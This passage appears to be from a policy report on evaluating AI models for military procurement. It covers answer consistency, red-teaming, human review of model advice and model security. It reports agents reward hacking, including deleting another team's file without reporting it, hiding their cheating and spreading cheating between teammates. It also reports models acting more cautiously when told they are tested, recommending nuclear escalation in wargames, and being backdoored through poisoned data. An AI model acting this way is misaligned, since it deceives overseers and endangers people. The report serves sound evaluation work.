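Most published scores give the share of questions a model gets right on a single try, so a model can score well and still answer inconsistently. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and tested 18 models on them. The prompts came in families of four closely related ones. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% when the test required consistently correct answers across repeated runs and related prompts.

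The drop is about what random mistakes would produce. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will be right four times in a row about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). The mistakes therefore seem to be spread across many questions rather than concentrated in a few that the models can't answer. All five models could get at least one right answer in every family. A buyer therefore has no list of bad topics to warn users about.

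Kelly and colleagues built their families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had already gotten wrong, so the 86% is not a forecast for ordinary staff work. Of the remaining wrong answers, 73% involved pictures, so a tool that only reads text might do better, though one for analyzing images might not.

*EarthRecord* (2026) is closer to military work. It tested agents on 226 questions about how land had changed, using four decades of satellite images, and ran each question three times. The average scores below are calculated from the paper's full counts, which list questions answered correctly in two runs separately from those answered correctly in one. The table combines those two groups.

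| Model | Average score on one run | Right in all three runs | Right in one or two | Wrong in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 174 | 18 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 164 | 36 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 93 | 83 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 42 | 100 | 84 |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Flash have the same average, but Gemini gave mixed results on twice as many questions. Which is better depends on the use. An analyst who can run each question three times and look into disagreements might prefer Gemini, because repeated runs more often reveal its mistakes. A unit that asks once and acts on the answer would not see those disagreements with either model. Repetition also has limits, since even the best model in the table got 20 questions wrong every time.

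*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gives a starker case, a set of 25 problems on which the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and its sibling GPT-6 Sol were too close to tell the models apart with confidence. Over three runs, Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while Sol solved only 16 every time and missed each of the other nine at least once. A requirement should therefore state how many runs it counts, for example "correct in all five runs on at least 95% of cases".

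### Attacks, and agents that cheat

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system reveal data it shouldn't, ignore its instructions or produce something forbidden. The sample-size arithmetic doesn't apply here, because an attacker can keep searching for the most damaging prompt instead of choosing prompts at random.

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, runs public contests in which people attack anonymous models for prizes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in the November 2026 contest, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against the toughest of 24 models and 11.4% of the time against the weakest. At a 0.3% success rate, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts, if the attempts were independent. A program could send that many in minutes. Red-teaming is a good way to prove that a weakness exists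 and to rank models that faced the same attackers. But if the attackers find no weakness, other attackers, or the same ones with more time, still might. The section on security covers the attacks.

Agents may also cheat with no attacker involved. An agent can satisfy whatever checks its work without doing the job, which engineers call reward hacking. A buyer who only counts completed tasks will count these cases as successes.

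Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026, and one of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark's 25 scenarios, which are set in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A military supply agent could similarly cancel another unit's order to meet its own budget.

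The rates vary widely by model. Gray Swan reports cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported 50.9% for Grok 4.7 from SpaceX. Google and SpaceX both supply the Pentagon. Google's models range from 8% to 63%, so approving "Gemini" as an agent would be nearly meaningless, and a contract has to name the exact version.

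Small gaps in the ranking are less reliable, because runs of the same scenario resemble each other, just as prompts from one template do. A model that never cheated in 25 unrelated scenarios could still cheat in up to about 11% of scenarios of that kind. The tracker is strong evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash is a poor choice for unsupervised work, but only weak evidence that a model at 0.8% is better than one at 1.1%. The scenarios also don't come from military work, so a low score is a reason to keep testing an agent on the buyer's own tasks.

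Asking an agent whether it cheated doesn't settle the matter. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five broke the rules without being told to, and most would not admit it afterwards. The institute used another model to read the full record of the tested models' reasoning and actions, and treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model may have missed some cases. Buyers should require suppliers to provide such records, and people should read a sample of them.

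Testing agents one at a time isn't enough if the military plans to use them in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. The rate was still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. The cheating also carried over to new problems. The experiments encouraged cheating to some extent by telling agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, but real workplaces often give the same impression. Teams of agents therefore need their own test, which should include planting one cheat and measuring how far it spreads.

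### People and the model together

If a person will check the model's work, the buyer has to test the person and the model together. In a hypothetical example, a model sorts reports and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of these mistakes, leaving 1% of all reports wrong. But they also wrongly overrule the model on 2% of the reports it got right, which adds another 1.9%, so the team is wrong 2.9% of the time. If reviewers working without the model are wrong 4% of the time, the team is an improvement.

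If the same reviewers have to work five times as fast and catch only 30% of the model's mistakes, the team's error rate rises to 5.4%, worse than either the model or the unhurried reviewers alone. Nobody could have predicted this from a test of the model alone. In MYSTIC DEPOT, the Pentagon asked for a comparison of people, AI and the two together, which is the right comparison as long as all three work at the pace the unit will face.

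To measure what share of mistakes reviewers catch, testers usually have to plant some. Estimating a catch rate of around 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 mistakes, and a model that is wrong 5% of the time would need about 1,200 reports to produce that many. Planting them is much quicker, but reviewers who find a mistake in every third report become suspicious and catch more than they normally would. It is best to spread the planted mistakes over several weeks of normal work and to tell reviewers only that some exist.

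The Pentagon's search for a replacement for Claude seems to have relied on a weaker kind of trial. Bloomberg's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) described tests, which began in March, of which models 25 of the department's "power users" liked best. Their preferences are useful to know because staff avoid tools they dislike. But people can like a model that is fluent and wrong, and power users are more skilled than the average user. The Pentagon may well have measured accuracy separately.

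### Operational test

In an operational test, typical users work with the whole system under conditions as close as possible to real use. For a headquarters tool, this could mean a week-long exercise with the normal staff, night shifts, a network that drops out, and reports that arrive late or contradict each other. Testers can see for the first time how the tool affects the work around it. The model may save an hour that the staff then spend reformatting its output, or officers may stop calling the battalions because the summary looks complete.

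A week-long exercise is a poor way to measure rare failures. It might produce 200 summaries, so even if none had errors, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.5%, and the true bound is higher because the summaries all concern the same exercise. The drone buyer has a similar problem. If 30 rescue workers send 100 messages each, they produce the required 3,000, but messages from one person share an accent and speech habits. With a ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is about 6, so a test with no errors would support a bound of only 0.6%, when the requirement is 0.1%. Having 300 workers send ten messages each would lower the bound to about 0.15%. The agency could record hundreds of voices beforehand, measure the error rate on the recordings, and use the flights to find out what the recordings missed.

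### Who should run the tests

Suppliers know their models best and can test them long before anyone else, but they want to sell them and don't know the buyer's work. The buyer's program office knows the work but wants to deliver on schedule, and its managers have usually promised that the system will succeed. An outside tester has no stake in the result, but may lack access, staff or knowledge of the task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon should stop relying on suppliers' tests and improvised ones, and instead lead its own testing, including after purchase.

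The Pentagon was already doing some of this with Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model for security and evaluate it independently before it is approved for operational use. Evaluators give the model prompts that mimic real applications and compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluation, and only responds to feedback and requests. This account rests on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not dispute, though it had good reason to if the evidence was wrong.

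This division of labor is sound, but the order's description omits the number of prompts, the tasks and the pass marks. An outsider therefore cannot tell how demanding the evaluation was. Cloud providers are independent of the developer, but they have a financial interest in the sale because they earn money when the Pentagon uses the models they host.

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it didn't trust the military services to judge their own weapons. The director reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress, and program managers have no authority over the office. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said the office had duplicated work done elsewhere and the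 cut would save about $300 million a year.

The argument about duplication has some merit. The services have their own test organizations, which run most operational tests, and the director's office mainly approves their plans and reviews their results. The office also concentrates on large weapons programs, so it might never have reviewed a chatbot bought through a prototype agreement. But the cut came just as the Pentagon began to buy language models in quantity, and few other offices could tell a program manager that a test was too easy. The director's office also helped develop the methods, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge it as one of two Pentagon offices that supported their study.

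Companies outside government, such as Gray Swan, publish useful comparisons of models. Gray Swan has an independence policy, but it does business in the industry it grades, and it can't test models on classified work. For low-consequence uses, the supplier's results and a short trial by the buyer should be enough. For anything that informs the use of force, people outside the program office should write the final test, keep the questions and decide whether the system passed.

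### Monitoring and retesting

Tests before purchase can't cover everything that will happen later, so the buyer has to keep checking the model after purchase. The simplest method is to have someone review a random sample of outputs every week. Suppose the accepted error rate is 2% and a unit checks 50 outputs a week, raising an alarm if four or more are wrong. At that error rate, it will get about one false alarm a year. If the error rate triples to 6%, the alarm will sound in about one week in three, so the unit should expect to notice after roughly three weeks. That delay is acceptable for routine summaries but far too long for target nominations, where monitoring can't make up for weak testing before purchase.

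The sample has to be random, because users mostly report the mistakes they can recognize, which are the less dangerous ones. For a sorting system, the sample must also include reports that the model discarded, since any relevant reports it missed will be among them.

A second method is to run a fixed set of questions every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. This quickly detects sudden changes, including those the supplier did not mention. Over time, though, staff tend to adjust the system until it does well on those questions, so testing also requires a separate set that they cannot access.

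Pentagon officials have worried in particular about "drift". In a March 2026 memo against Anthropic, Emil Michael wrote that Claude could degrade as the company introduced new data. The court found no support for this. A deployed Claude model can't change on its own, and Anthropic can't alter it from outside. To improve it, the company has to train a new model and replace the old one, so the buyer of a model deployed this way can know exactly when the weights change. Other services may work differently, so the contract should require notice of any change to the model.

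A system can get worse even if its weights stay the same. For example, the enemy may adopt new vehicles, a battalion may change its report format, or someone may add outdated manuals to the search index. A buyer should therefore decide in advance which changes trigger a retest and how extensive each retest should be.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version, even under the same product name | The buyer's own test, attacks and, for agents, cheating; repeat the trials with users if its answers look or read differently |
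| Fine-tuning (covered in its own section) | At least as much as for a new version |
| New standing instructions, filters or settings | The buyer's own test, including refusals |
| New documents or data feeds | Questions that depend on them, and attacks hidden in them |
| New tools or permissions for an agent | Everything required for the most harmful new action |
| New users, language, region or pace of work | Trials with those people, under those conditions |
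| New purpose, or output going to a new office | Start again from the requirement |
| A serious error, or an alarm from monitoring | The failed case and many varied cases like it |

Fully retesting every small change would halt the program, and staff would soon stop reporting changes. If the buyer has its own automated test that runs overnight at little cost, staff have no reason to skip it, and they can reserve the expensive trials for changes that affect users or permissions.

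When a new version arrives, the buyer should run both it and the old one on the same questions, several times each, because one-off comparisons are unreliable. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* reports two apparent gaps between newer and older models, only one of which held up on retesting. In one retest, Claude Opus 5 solved 28 problems and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, solved 24. The two differed on eight problems, and the newer model did better on six of them. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

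A better average can also hide new mistakes. If a new version fixes six old errors in a hundred cases and introduces three, its score rises by three points, but staff who have learned to look for the old errors may miss the new ones. Before the switch, the tester should list the cases that got worse and show them to the people who use the system. If a security flaw forces an overnight change, there won't be time for that, but the buyer can still run the automated test before switching, keep the old version ready if that is safe, and finish the rest of the retest within a fixed number of days.

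## Models that advise on military force, and the people who check them

Some military questions have no correct answer that a tester can look up, such as whether a navy should have turned its ships around. Researchers study advice on these questions by putting language models into simulated crises and recording what they recommend and what changes their recommendations. Armed forces usually respond to worrying results by promising that a person will check the advice. Whether this check helps depends on how often the person catches a bad recommendation, which researchers have also begun to measure.

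### The first wargames

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days, choosing each country's actions from a list of 27 that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each simulation ten times. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which reused the game, reports that all five models escalated early and that their decisions followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model without the usual extra training on human preferences, was the most aggressive. Ordinary customers never had access to that version, so its behavior is weak evidence about commercial products.

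*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with human experts in a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, and the differences on the rest varied by model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they were asked for actions directly or told to write out a discussion among the players. The models failed to reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and preferences, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a model as a stand-in for a particular enemy commander.

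In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava and colleagues had five models answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. They report that each model's answers differed in meaning far more than rewording could explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent. Answers were more consistent when the question concerned one specific incident, perhaps because fewer sensible options remained, so a staff that wants consistent advice should probably ask narrow questions.

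### Nuclear crises with newer models

All the models in those studies are now obsolete, but newer ones have shown similar problems. In March 2025, CSIS published the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, which tested seven models on 400 scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more than the others. The models also tended to recommend more forceful action when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China or Russia.

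In August 2026, CSIS followed this with a much larger study of nuclear policy, conducted with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and some of the wording, and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. About half of the scenarios concerned escalation. In those, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but the share that recommended either using or threatening to use them ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, a model from another Chinese developer. The table shows how often each model repeated its own advice.

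| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear option in some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% of questions | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Two officers who asked DeepSeek the same question would often have received different advice. But consistent advice isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended actual nuclear use most often.

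The country being advised again made a large difference, but in a different direction. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31% of the advice to North Korea and 10% of the advice to the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines. A quarter of the answers that Jensen and colleagues reviewed for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The two CSIS studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different models on different kinds of force. But a buyer can't assume that a bias found in one study will appear in another model or with another kind of question.

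The multiple-choice format also distorted some results. GLM and Gemini chose not to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time, but their only options were to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample, the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. The study also had no human comparison, so it doesn't show how often a group of experts would have agreed.

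In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

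Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme step, and a rule that simulates accidents turned it into all-out war. GPT-5.2's behavior also changed more than the other models' when a game had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one, counting a game against itself as two appearances. The deadline games had different storylines, so time pressure may not be the only cause. Still, a buyer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have concluded that it was cautious.

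The games encouraged aggression. They had winners and losers, and some profiles described the leaders as unpredictable. In one game, Claude justified its escalation by citing its instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". People playing the same games might also have used nuclear weapons, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

### One sentence can change the advice

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy its opponent without any risk of retaliation. The prompt presented the crisis as a board game, because several models refused the direct question, and it left out civilians and ethics entirely. Each model faced three versions of the crisis in four languages, 30 times each. Five of the models launched in nearly every condition. Others depended heavily on the language, as in the version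 where the model's side was already winning and had no need to launch:

| Language of the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched | Gemini Pro 3.1 launched |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 53% |
| Japanese | 0% | 13% |
| French | 0% | 100% |
| Portuguese | 17% | 100% |

French made Claude more restrained and Gemini less so, so neither language is safer in general. Touchent also added a line to the English prompt instructing the model to do all its reasoning in English, and Claude's launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. An integrator might add such a line just to make the system's records easier to read. An allied ministry can't rely on tests in English if its officers will work in another language, and the U.S. Defense Department can't rely on them if somebody later edits the standing instructions.

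In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) found that models rated themselves less willing to start a war when told they were being tested, which is a problem for the people who test them. The study asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to rate their willingness from 0 to 100, given short forecasts such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half of the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", which lowered the average score from 21 to 7. Every model's score fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from 27 to almost zero.

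The extra sentence mostly reduced the weight the models gave to the chance of success and public support. It did not clearly increase the weight they gave to civilian deaths. Chupilkin doesn't claim the models were deceiving anyone, and the sentence was unusually blunt. But a buyer who tells a model the purpose of a test may see gentler behavior than military units will get.

Elbaum and Panter, who work with the Council on Foreign Relations, conclude from this sensitivity to wording that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They replayed the neutral scenario from the Rivera game with one small model, Mistral 7B, ten times for each setting. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, cut the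 score by up to 48%.

Elbaum and Panter's fixes take little effort, and a buyer should try them. But if fifty words can halve escalation, different wording can increase it, and the writer may not notice. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so their experiment can't show whether the advice was prudent or timid. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the differences between models either. They note that the 2025 CSIS study found large differences with the temperature already at zero.

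### Artificial scenarios and outdated models

An officer could fairly object that no headquarters would decide to go to war by asking a model to choose from five lettered options. In a real staff, a model would have documents, standing instructions and follow-up questions, and lawyers, intelligence officers and a commander would review its advice. It would rarely be asked to make the final decision. Even the newest models in these experiments already have successors.

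A game cannot show how often a model would recommend escalation in a real headquarters, or whether the staff would listen. But in the experiments, different models gave clearly different advice on identical facts, and one model's advice could change with the language, the deadline or a single sentence. Anyone who wants to use a model for advice on military force should have to show that its advice does not vary in these ways.

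A buyer can find out by rerunning the tests on the system it plans to use, with its real instructions, documents and settings, as Jensen and colleagues recommend. They have published their scenarios and Payne has published his code, but this material may be in models' training data, so the buyer should write similar scenarios of its own. Past staff exercises are a good source because they record officers' decisions, which provide the human comparison that most of the published studies lack. The tester can then change one thing at a time.

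| Change to the scenario | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|
| Order of the options, or harmless rewording | No |
| Language of the prompt or the reasoning | No |
| A sentence saying that this is a test | No |
| The country receiving the advice | Only where its doctrine, forces or alliances matter |
| A deadline | Perhaps, but experienced officers should find the reason convincing |
| A new fact, such as civilians nearby or an ally that withdraws | Yes, if it matters to the decision |

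The last row is important because a system that always recommends restraint would do well on the first three but be useless. Each version needs more than five runs. If a system recommends a nuclear option one time in five, that recommendation has a 33% chance of not appearing in five runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the tester needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Some runs should also let the system answer freely, since a fixed list can force it into advice it wouldn't otherwise give.

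These tests can reveal that a model is a bad adviser, but passing them doesn't prove that it will advise well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is currently no way to verify whether a model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A military that uses a model for advice on force therefore depends on the people who check the model.

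### When human review is meaningful

Human review is meaningful if the reviewer could realistically have stopped a bad recommendation. The reviewer needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the model, the competence to judge the case, and the authority to refuse, and without all four a signature is not evidence of review.

Time is the easiest limit on human review to calculate. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that an Army corps using the Maven system did targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the output is the same, each person is responsible for a hundred times as much of it. Suppose a careful review takes 30 minutes and a unit has four reviewers who can each spend ten hours a day on it. Together they can review 80 target nominations a day. If the software produces 400 a day, the unit must either leave 320 unapproved or approve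 some without a careful review.

More time for review doesn't always help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, believe that early reports that Israeli reviewers had only seconds per target were probably wrong, and that what mattered was the level of confidence commanders accepted. If so, giving the reviewers an hour per target might have changed little, because under the rules they would still have had to approve targets on weak evidence.

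Independent information means the original intercept, image or report. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary can check only whether it sounds plausible, and language models are very good at producing plausible text. Asking the same model to explain its reasoning doesn't solve this, because the explanation can repeat the mistake. In the Gaza case where a model mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment", a reviewer could not have found the error from the translation alone.

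Accidents involving older machines show why competence matters. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to errors in the automated identification system and partly to crews' habit of leaving it on its automatic settings. A person who can overrule a machine is a safeguard only if their overrides are right more often than wrong. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

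A reviewer's authority to reject a target is the hardest to see from outside. A captain may have a "reject" button but be under pressure from a colonel who wants fifty targets by noon. The software also pushes the captain toward approval if rejecting a target requires a written explanation and approving it takes one click. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, warns that such tools can contribute to misidentified targets and unintended escalation even when a human formally remains in control. IAPS recommends clear human accountability, acquisition standards for how reliable the tools are and how well they can be monitored, more research, and training for commanders as well as operators.

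### How people respond to machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Horowitz and Kahn tested for both in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

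People who knew very little about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. But the pattern suggests that a little knowledge can make people more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. A one-hour introduction to AI for all staff could conceivably have the same effect.

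Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong on one of the easier tasks, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, skill at the task and knowledge of AI. The paper's better-known figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count trials where the advice was correct.

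This result is encouraging for training, but the experiment can't prove that training caused it. The cadets were volunteers, and the two groups took the test three years apart. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Every participant also made a judgment before seeing the advice. Many real systems show the recommendation first, which could easily make people rely on it more.

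The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected it in about 45% of all the trials analyzed, although some participants may have been confident in their own answers. Less automation bias therefore doesn't mean people use the machine better, and a buyer has to measure both how often they accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). In the experiment, that description had no connection to whether the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues treat the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in real life it often would be. But officers who trust tested systems more are vulnerable to a false claim of testing, so nobody should tell staff that a tool is "tested" unless it has passed a test of the task they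 are doing.

Better models can also make reviewers worse at catching mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate. For example, if a model is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its mistakes, 1% of the final results are wrong. If a new version is wrong only 1% of the time but bored reviewers catch just 30% of its mistakes, 0.7% of the final results are wrong, so a fivefold drop in the model's error rate reduces the final error rate by less than a third.

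*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, published by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the main risks of military AI come from over-reliance on the technology rather than from the technology itself. The two are less distinct than this suggests, because if reviewers catch a fixed share of a model's mistakes, doubling the mistakes also doubles the number they miss.

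### Directive 3000.09 and models that only advise

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but those outside a few exempt categories need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

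A model that only advises usually falls outside the directive. If a chatbot ranks possible targets and an officer enters the coordinates of one into a separate weapon, the chatbot isn't part of a weapon system. But a model that points out possible targets to an operator from inside the weapon's own software is covered, because the directive counts that as a function of semi-autonomous weapons. Such a model has to meet the directive's standards for testing and human judgment, though it normally wouldn't need the senior review as long as the operator still selects the targets.

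An officer who approves fifty of a chatbot's suggested targets in five minutes has formally selected all fifty. The directive sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A supplier's ban on autonomous lethal use can have the same gap, because a person approved each strike. The law of war still applies to the strikes, but it doesn't specify how a program office should test the reviewers.

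This version of the directive dates from January 2023. Kahn and colleagues still cited it in May 2026, but a contract should refer to whichever version is in force at signing.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says that states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't specify how well those people must perform after training, so the buyer has to set that standard.

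### Testing the reviewers

The standard can follow from the errors the buyer is willing to accept. Suppose a targeting aid gets 4% of its nominations wrong, and the buyer accepts at most 0.5% after review. The reviewers then have to catch at least

1 − 0.5/4 = 87.5%

of the model's mistakes. The cadets resisted about 92% of the AI's wrong advice and the public about 82%, so the cadets would pass and the public would fail. But they could check the aircraft against a simple guide, and real nominations are much harder to verify.

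Reviewers working at wartime pace must catch all of at least 23 independent planted errors to show with 95% confidence that they meet the standard. If they miss one, the test needs 37 errors, with the other 36 caught. Some of the errors should be omissions, such as a summary that leaves out a report of a school next door, because the aircraft experiments tested only whether people follow wrong advice. The tester should also include correct recommendations that look odd and count how many the reviewers reject.

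It is harder to plant an error when a question has no right answer, as in a crisis. Because the models' answers vary between runs, the tester can instead find a question on which the system sometimes recommends force and sometimes restraint, then show half of the reviewers one recommendation and the other half the opposite. If both halves approve at about the same high rate, they are probably approving whatever they see.

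The buyer should also require the system to support the reviewers. For the most serious decisions, it should record the reviewer's judgment before showing its recommendation, and put the original sources one click away. It should stop producing nominations when the reviewers' queue is full. Rejecting should take no more effort than approving. Someone outside the chain of command should see how often each reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who approves 300 nominations in a row from a model that is wrong 4% of the time has probably approved about 12 mistakes.

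Thorough review takes time that the software was supposed to save. A commander under attack may reasonably accept a faster, less thorough review, but should know from earlier tests how many more mistakes will get through. If reviewers can't catch the required share of mistakes at wartime pace, the unit should slow the system down or keep it out of targeting, even if the model has passed every test.

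## Security of the model and its supply

The tests described so far assume that the supplier delivered the model it promised and that nobody has tampered with it. An enemy will try to make both assumptions false. Buyers often use the word "security" for three separate things. Hosting security keeps outsiders away from the computers that run the model and the data that passes through them. Model security concerns whether somebody has corrupted the model or can take control of it through the text it reads. Developer security concerns whether a thief or a dishonest employee can copy or change the weights at the company that developed the model.

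A buyer can have a secure data center, a trustworthy supplier, or a secure model without having the others. A poisoned model can run in a well-protected data center, and a company with loyal staff and good physical security can sell a model that follows instructions hidden in an enemy document.

### What a cloud authorization examines

Before a unit puts data into a commercial cloud service, a Pentagon official has to authorize the service for data of that sensitivity. Impact Level 2 covers public information and Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records. Level 5 adds more sensitive unclassified information, including what national security systems hold, and Level 6 covers secret data. (The Pentagon merged Levels 1 and 3 into the ones above them years ago.)

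The provider documents how it meets the required security controls, most of them from a NIST catalog, and assessors check the evidence. They look at who can log in, how the service encrypts data, how fast staff install security patches, what the logs record, and how well the provider separates military data from other customers' data. The higher levels add requirements for isolation and for the people who run the service. The official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

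The evidence for the security authorization covers controls such as passwords, encryption and logs, but not the model's answers. If the provider replaced the model with a program that gave the same answer to every question, those controls would still work and the evidence would be as good as before.

A closed network limits some kinds of damage. A model on a secret network cannot send files to an outside address, even if hostile text contains instructions to do so. But the model's weights are brought in from outside, along with any defects they have.

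Congress wants these authorizations to go faster. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1521 of that act, the annual defense policy law, sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud services. Such timelines are reasonable for hosting, as long as nobody presents the authorization of a service as approval of the model it hosts.

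### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Developers train models on text from much of the internet, so anyone who can publish a web page may be able to plant malicious text in the training data, an attack called data poisoning. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a prompt contains a certain trigger.

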